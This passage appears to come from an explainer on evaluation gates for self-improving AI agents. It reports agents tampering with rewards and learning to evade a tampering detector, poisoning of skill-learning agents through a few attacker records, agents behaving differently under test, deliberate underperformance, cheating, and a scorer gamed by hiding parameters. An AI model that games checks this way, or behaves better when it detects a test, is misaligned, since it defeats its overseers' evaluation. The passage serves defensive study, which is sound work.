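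The results average only two training runs per method, although they varied little between runs. A neural network trained on the true rewards gave the approval, so the experiment did not test whether people could judge actions that the agent had not taken. The blocks did not strictly satisfy the assumption about corruption, so the method may tolerate some departures from it.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent trained with the penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A gate that works on today's agent may therefore stop working once later versions have been selected for passing it.

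A gate can't adopt decoupled approval unchanged. The method relies on corruption averaging out over thousands of small updates, while a gate makes one decision about a whole change. A single inflated rating could decide the verdict on Proposal A. The shop would have to apply the same idea across many tickets, so that the reply that affects the ratings isn't systematically the one staff are rating.

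### Records that outsiders supply

The agent's records also contain what other people wrote and did. If the support agent learns from past tickets, a few people who submit the same false account of how the shop settles claims could influence the agent's next proposal.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind, called PoisonedEvolution, in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. Their main target was SkillClaw, a system that collects work sessions from many users and turns recurring practices into shared skills. The attacker could contribute sessions but could not edit the skills or see how the system produced them. The harmful instructions pointed to harmless stand-ins, and nobody carried them out.

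When 3 of 30 records came from the attacker, the harmful instruction entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). The rate ranged from 70% to 100% across language models. In Trace2Skill, which analyses each record separately before merging the lessons, the attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%).

A smaller experiment with one model varied the number of records:

| Attacker's records out of 30 | Trials in which the instruction entered the skill | 95% interval |
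|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 25 | 7% to 41% |
| 2 | 21 of 25 | 64% to 95% |
| 3 | 25 of 25 | 86% to 100% |

The rise from one record to two is clear even in samples this small, but the difference between two and three could be chance. With 3 attacker records among 100, the attack still worked in 22 of 25 trials, so adding honest records gave little protection. These systems are meant to ignore accidents and learn from repeated experience, which is what two or three consistent records look like.

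The main SkillClaw tests left out two optional quality checks, including one that verifies a skill before publication. They covered only one round of learning and examined only the skill's text. The figures therefore show how easily a harmful proposal can arise, but not how often one would pass an independent gate.

However, an ordinary performance test might not stop a poisoned skill. On 100 normal spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill fully solved 20%, compared with 18% for an agent without any skill. The gate would also need to test for the forbidden behaviour or check where the supporting records came from.

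Chen and colleagues piloted such a check. It required support from at least three users and three separate groups of records, with no group providing a majority of the support. It blocked all 25 poisoned skills whose support came from one group and accepted a skill with varied support. But the researchers tested only one such acceptable skill and assumed that the system could already group the records. An attacker with several convincing accounts might also pass the check.

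Once the agent follows a poisoned skill, its new records will contain the practice it teaches, and in later rounds these records may look like independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues did not measure this effect. An evaluator could test for it by running the agent without the skill and checking whether the practice still appears useful.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), Roesner and Kohno developed agents on a poisoned benchmark whose tasks gave the agents a valid reason to skip checking websites' security certificates. Skipping the check was a reasonable lesson from those tasks, but by the third generation the agents in both poisoned runs had made it a standing instruction. On ten new tasks where skipping the check was unnecessary, only agents that had developed on a clean benchmark wrote safe code. Two poisoned runs show that this can happen, but are too few to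 estimate how often it would.

An agent can learn a bad rule even from accurate records. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that learns from attacks. The defence correctly identifies an attack, then derives a rule so broad that it also blocks legitimate actions. *OEP* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that learn from their tasks, when experiences that are correct in one setting do not transfer to others. After several real frauds involving late parcels, the shop's agent might propose refusing every claim about a late parcel. A protected case with an honest customer whose parcel was late would expose the fault, but checking whether the frauds happened would not.

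Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that, even without an attack, experience from purely benign tasks could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience being mostly about carrying out tasks. A support agent whose notes describe hundreds of successful refunds and hardly any justified refusals might similarly become too willing to grant refunds.

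### Assigned tasks, early baselines and paired replay

The evaluator can remove most of the agent's influence over the ticket mix by drawing test tickets from everything customers send, before the agent sees them. Both versions must then attempt every test ticket. If one version passes a ticket to staff, the evaluator counts that as an outcome instead of leaving the ticket out.

The agent still has some influence on the evidence because customers react to it. People it wrongly refused may stop writing, so the tickets that would have exposed the fault no longer arrive. To fill this gap, the shop can add older tickets and cases written by staff. Pu and colleagues describe a related problem in model training. Replacing earlier data with generated samples can remove rare patterns, so later diagnosis overlooks failures involving them. Keeping real examples alongside the generated samples reduces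 that risk.

A baseline measured before the proposal helps the evaluator detect a weakened incumbent. The evaluator should measure it on a fixed schedule, so that a bad month does not affect when the measurement happens. Suppose the incumbent resolved 50% of 200 assigned tickets when the shop installed it, but resolves only 40% of 200 similar tickets in the new comparison. Chance alone would produce a fall that large only about 2% of the time, so the evaluator should look for a cause before it uses the comparison to accept any candidate.

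The earlier baseline can't simply replace the new one, because the shop's products, couriers and customers change. The decline may also be real, and the candidate may be the right fix for it. The earlier baseline is most useful as a warning that something other than the proposed change has affected the comparison.

In paired replay, the evaluator starts both versions from the same state. It restores the same ticket, order data and stored notes for each run, and uses the same random settings where the software allows it. Pu and colleagues cite two systems with related designs. Trace Evolution Bench rescores unchanged agents with matched random settings to separate real gains from variation in the evaluation. ImageRSI, which generates images, compares results with and without a reusable lesson while keeping the request, the generator's settings and the random seed the same.

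Pairing prevents either version from getting easier tickets, and a website failure can affect both equally. But the saved state still reflects how the old agent behaved. If it always asked for a photo first, the evaluator has no record of what customers would have said to a different question. A simulated customer can supply an answer, but it may not be what a real one would say. Pu and colleagues also warn that a version preferred in a test may do worse once deploying it changes how people or other agents respond.

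### Tests the agent recognises

All three remedies depend on the agent behaving in a test as it does at work. A language model may recognise a test from an old date on a replayed ticket, an invented customer or a payment tool that moves no money. If it is more careful in tests, the gate will miss faults that customers encounter. If it holds back while running the old configuration, that configuration will look weaker than it is.

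There is some evidence that an agent's measured behaviour depends on the conditions of the test. Pu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which van der Weij and colleagues made models underperform, which distorted measures of what the models could do. This shows that scores can be made too low, not that models choose to lower them. In Ghosh's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated less when it saw a notice that the session was recorded, but this does not show whether it could recognise a test by itself.

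A comparison between two versions of an agent can still be accurate when both behave differently in tests. If testing lowers both error rates by 8 percentage points, the difference between them stays the same, although both versions look better than they are. The comparison can be wrong when testing affects one version more than the other, for example because a candidate's new instruction mentions audits and makes the model look for signs of one.

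Random audits of live work can detect this kind of gap. Suppose a version mishandles 2% of tickets in replay but 10% in live work. Staff check 100 live tickets, chosen at random after the agent has finished with them, and investigate if at least six were mishandled. They would detect the problem 94% of the time. If the live rate were also 2%, they would investigate unnecessarily less than 2% of the time.

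A gap between replay and live results does not prove that the agent recognised the test, because the two sets of tickets may differ in difficulty. The audit must also include tickets that the agent closed early or passed on, and staff must judge them from the original messages instead of the agent's summaries. Audits find faults only after customers have experienced them, so they suit mistakes that the shop can fix.

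The shop could reduce the difference further by testing on live tickets. Software would pick a few at random and have both versions draft a reply. Staff would judge the drafts without knowing which version wrote which, and a coin toss would decide which reply the customer received. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a supervisor scores every action before the agent takes it. They call it impractical as a general training method, but it may be practical for a small sample. Both versions would answer the same tickets, the customer's reaction to a draft could not affect its rating, and the tickets would contain no sign of a test. However, the comparison would cover only the first reply, because the rest of the conversation depends on which draft the customer received.

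## What no automatic gate can guarantee

Better tickets, paired runs and live audits all reduce a gate's mistakes, but computer scientists have proved that no automatic gate can avoid mistakes altogether if it has to judge every program an agent might propose. The proofs don't depend on small samples or biased evaluators, and would hold even if the shop's evaluator could read the candidate's entire code and test it with no time limit, provided that it always reached a verdict eventually.

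### Soundness and completeness

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat the incumbent and the candidate as two programs, *p* and *q*. Each has a true score, *J*, which is how well the program really does, whether or not anyone can measure it. The gate is a program *V* that always halts. *V*(*p*, *q*) is 1 if it accepts the replacement of *p* by *q*, and 0 if it rejects it. The gate can have two desirable properties:

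- soundness: if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, then *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), so the gate never accepts a change that is not an improvement
- completeness: if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), then *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, so the gate never rejects an improvement

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can have both. For any gate that always halts, they construct a candidate that it gets wrong.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, when it receives the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The incumbent *p* outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate *q* contains a copy of the gate and follows these steps:

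1. Work out the gate's verdict on replacing *p* with *q*.
2. If the verdict is "accept", output 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", output 1.

Step 1 always finishes because the gate always halts. The gate then has two possible verdicts, and both are wrong:

| Gate's verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | True scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | *J*(*q*) = 0, *J*(*p*) = 0 | Accepted a change that is no improvement |
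| Reject | 1 | *J*(*q*) = 1, *J*(*p*) = 0 | Rejected an improvement |

The gate's verdict on these two programs is fixed, and the candidate *q* calculates it in advance instead of waiting for it and then changing its behaviour. A time limit on the gate doesn't prevent this. If the gate keeps the incumbent whenever its time runs out, *q* can count the same steps and treat a timeout as a rejection.

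### How a program can refer to itself

To submit its own code to the gate, *q* needs a complete copy of that code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result in computing, shows that a program in any general-purpose language can produce such a copy without having to contain an endless series of copies within copies. One method is to write the program in two parts, a set of instructions and a quotation of those instructions. The program then reproduces its whole text by writing out the quotation twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out an easier method in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*: on an ordinary computer, a program can copy its code from memory.

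The result is closely related to Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure that always halts can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Once the incumbent is fixed, "does better than the incumbent" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds, for each gate, an explicit candidate that defeats it.

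The same argument works if we replace the simple score with any other that depends only on a program's behaviour and gives at least two programs different values. It does not cover properties of a program's text. A gate could check without error whether a new prompt is shorter than the old one, but that would not show whether the agent had improved.

### Searching, tossing coins and remembering

Moser and colleagues prove that it is also impossible in general to build a gate that picks an improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This holds even if the gate can skip doubtful proposals instead of judging every one, and can read the code that generates the list.

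Their list contains one unusual candidate and copies of the incumbent. The unusual candidate outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if the gate doesn't. The gate therefore chooses a useless change if it picks this candidate or a copy, and misses an improvement if it picks nothing.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate uses coin tosses and is wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate. Because it always halts, only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible for each candidate, so another program could try them all and give the more likely verdict. That program would be a gate with no randomness and no errors, which the first theorem rules out. The betting test described earlier doesn't contradict this, because it limits how often a useless change passes but not how often a good one fails to pass.

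At any given moment, a gate that stores earlier proposals behaves like a gate without a memory, so some candidate defeats it in that state. Hiding the gate makes such a candidate harder to write, but one still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that relies on a person's judgment, because its verdict is no longer the output of a program, though that person may be wrong.

### What bounded tests restore, and what they cost

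The guarantees hold again if the gate limits what it has to evaluate. Moser and colleagues limit each test run to *T* steps, and also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate runs the incumbent and then each candidate for at most *T* steps, and picks the first candidate that scores higher than the incumbent within that limit. Any candidate it picks improves this bounded score, and it always finds such a candidate if the list contains one. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them before the test.

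The self-referential candidate no longer works because it would have to run the gate inside itself. The gate may spend *T* steps on a single candidate, so it needs more than *T* steps in total. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

This solution can take a lot of computing time. Suppose a checker must decide whether a program will perform a forbidden action within *T* steps. In the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that a checker that is always right must spend roughly *T* steps on some programs. If it answered much sooner, a program could run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Reading the code can therefore be faster than running it in a sandbox only if the checker sometimes makes a mistake or declines to answer.

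The more serious cost is that the guarantee covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
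| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and give up on another that it used to solve slowly. The gate counts slow solutions as failures, so its score reflects the gain but not the loss. With 2*k* tasks, *k* updates raise the bounded score from 0 to *k* and lower the true score from 2*k* to *k*.

Protected cases would not stop this decline. The abandoned tasks already counted as failures, so none of them would be protected, and no task's measured result gets worse. Lonkar's limit on total loss over many updates would not help either, because it applies only to what the organisation measures.

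No update in the chain refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. The same decline could happen in the shop if the evaluator counted every ticket still open after a day as a failure. The agent might resolve simple tickets faster by abandoning difficult ones that used to take it three days. Moser and colleagues suggest occasional tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't establish how fast the decline could be if the agent adapted to the schedule of those tests. Their chain shows that a decline is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary updates would cause one.

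### The price of never accepting a bad change

The first theorem shows that a sound gate, one that never accepts a useless or harmful change, must miss some good ones. It doesn't show that safe self-modification is impossible, since a gate can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that starts with a program and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, its goal and what it knows about its environment. Part of the program searches for proofs. The system rewrites itself only after it has proved that making the change now has higher expected value than keeping the current program and continuing to search for a better change.

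Most gate designs keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach. A Gödel machine, by contrast, may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, and may replace its goal if the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old one. The proof requirement takes the place of a separate evaluator, which makes the reasoning harder because a machine that approves a new version of its own judgment must show that decisions the new version has not yet made will be sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code such a machine may rewrite, which brings the design closer to an ordinary gate.

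Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Moser and colleagues add that a gate that requires proof misses infinitely many real improvements. If an incumbent scores 0 because it runs forever, proving that a candidate is better requires proving that the incumbent never stops, and no proof system can do that for every such program.

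The axioms are a bigger obstacle in practice. To prove that Proposal A, the new rule on damage reports, would improve the service, the shop would need axioms about how customers respond to it. If the axioms were wrong, a valid proof could still lead to a bad change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test because such axioms and proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems. It also puts the evaluator back outside the part the system can change.

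Statistical gates also reject good changes, and a calculation in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) suggests how many they can reject. Suppose a gate receives one score for each change, and the scores of good and bad changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the gate may accept only one in a million bad changes, it can accept at most about 87 in a million good ones. That result assumes a fixed amount of evidence. If the curves overlapped only because of random variation in the test, 25 times as many test cases would put them five standard deviations apart, and the gate could accept about 60% of good changes under the same limit on bad ones.

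Scrivens also describes a gate that accepts a change to a model's weights only if the change is too small to take the model's behaviour outside a safety margin. On GPT-2, a small, old language model, the gate accepted 35% of the safe changes. Its guarantee there depended on estimates of how sharply the model's behaviour could vary with its weights. The method has no obvious counterpart for prompts, because an edit as small as adding "not" can reverse an instruction.

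Many useful gates avoid the general problem by judging only a restricted kind of change. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some that are safe. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, in a way that guarantees the systems halt, instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards.

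### How far the worst case describes real agents

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from results of this kind that nobody can fully certify the safety of a system that can run any program and modify itself without limit, and that handing the task to a more capable supervisor only moves the problem up a level. Schmidhuber, by contrast, argued that Rice's theorem concerns infinite sets of cases, which hardly matter to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime.

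Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study a language model that can run programs as tools. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a checker could always work out whether it would run a dangerous program, but not necessarily in a practical amount of time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case.

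Safety can also be hard to certify without self-reference. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe there is no such number but have not proved it, so nobody can certify that the program is safe. An agent can have the same structure if it runs a long calculation and takes a risky step only when the calculation finishes.

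To see how common hard cases are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. He then wrote a program to defeat each of eight checkers. The checker that ran its program for the whole time limit was right, but the other seven failed at every time limit he tried.

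Random programs are therefore much easier to judge than programs designed to defeat the checker. But the error rates exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine, which may include some of the hardest. An agent's proposals are also not random, because the agent writes them for a purpose and may learn from earlier verdicts.

Even so, an agent that wanted its changes accepted would have little reason to write the first theorem's candidate, which is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Any bad candidate that passes would be enough, and a flawed measure can let one pass without any self-reference. In Ganesan's experiment, for example, an agent moved four of a network's five parameters to a place where the scorer didn't count them. Moser and colleagues regard their candidate as a formal counterpart of such cases, but the practical failures are easier to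 produce and often easier to fix. The shop's gate is much more likely to fail because of a poor measure or too few tickets than because of a limit on computation.

The theorems are more useful for deciding which promises the shop should ask for. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements that can be settled by observing what the program does. For example, the shop can use a log to confirm that the agent looked up the delivery date before replying to a particular ticket, and nothing the agent does later can change that. But the shop can't confirm that the agent will never reveal a customer's address, however long it watches. For that kind of rule, the shop would do better to restrict what the agent can send, or block the message as the agent tries to send it, than to rely on a gate to predict the agent's behaviour.
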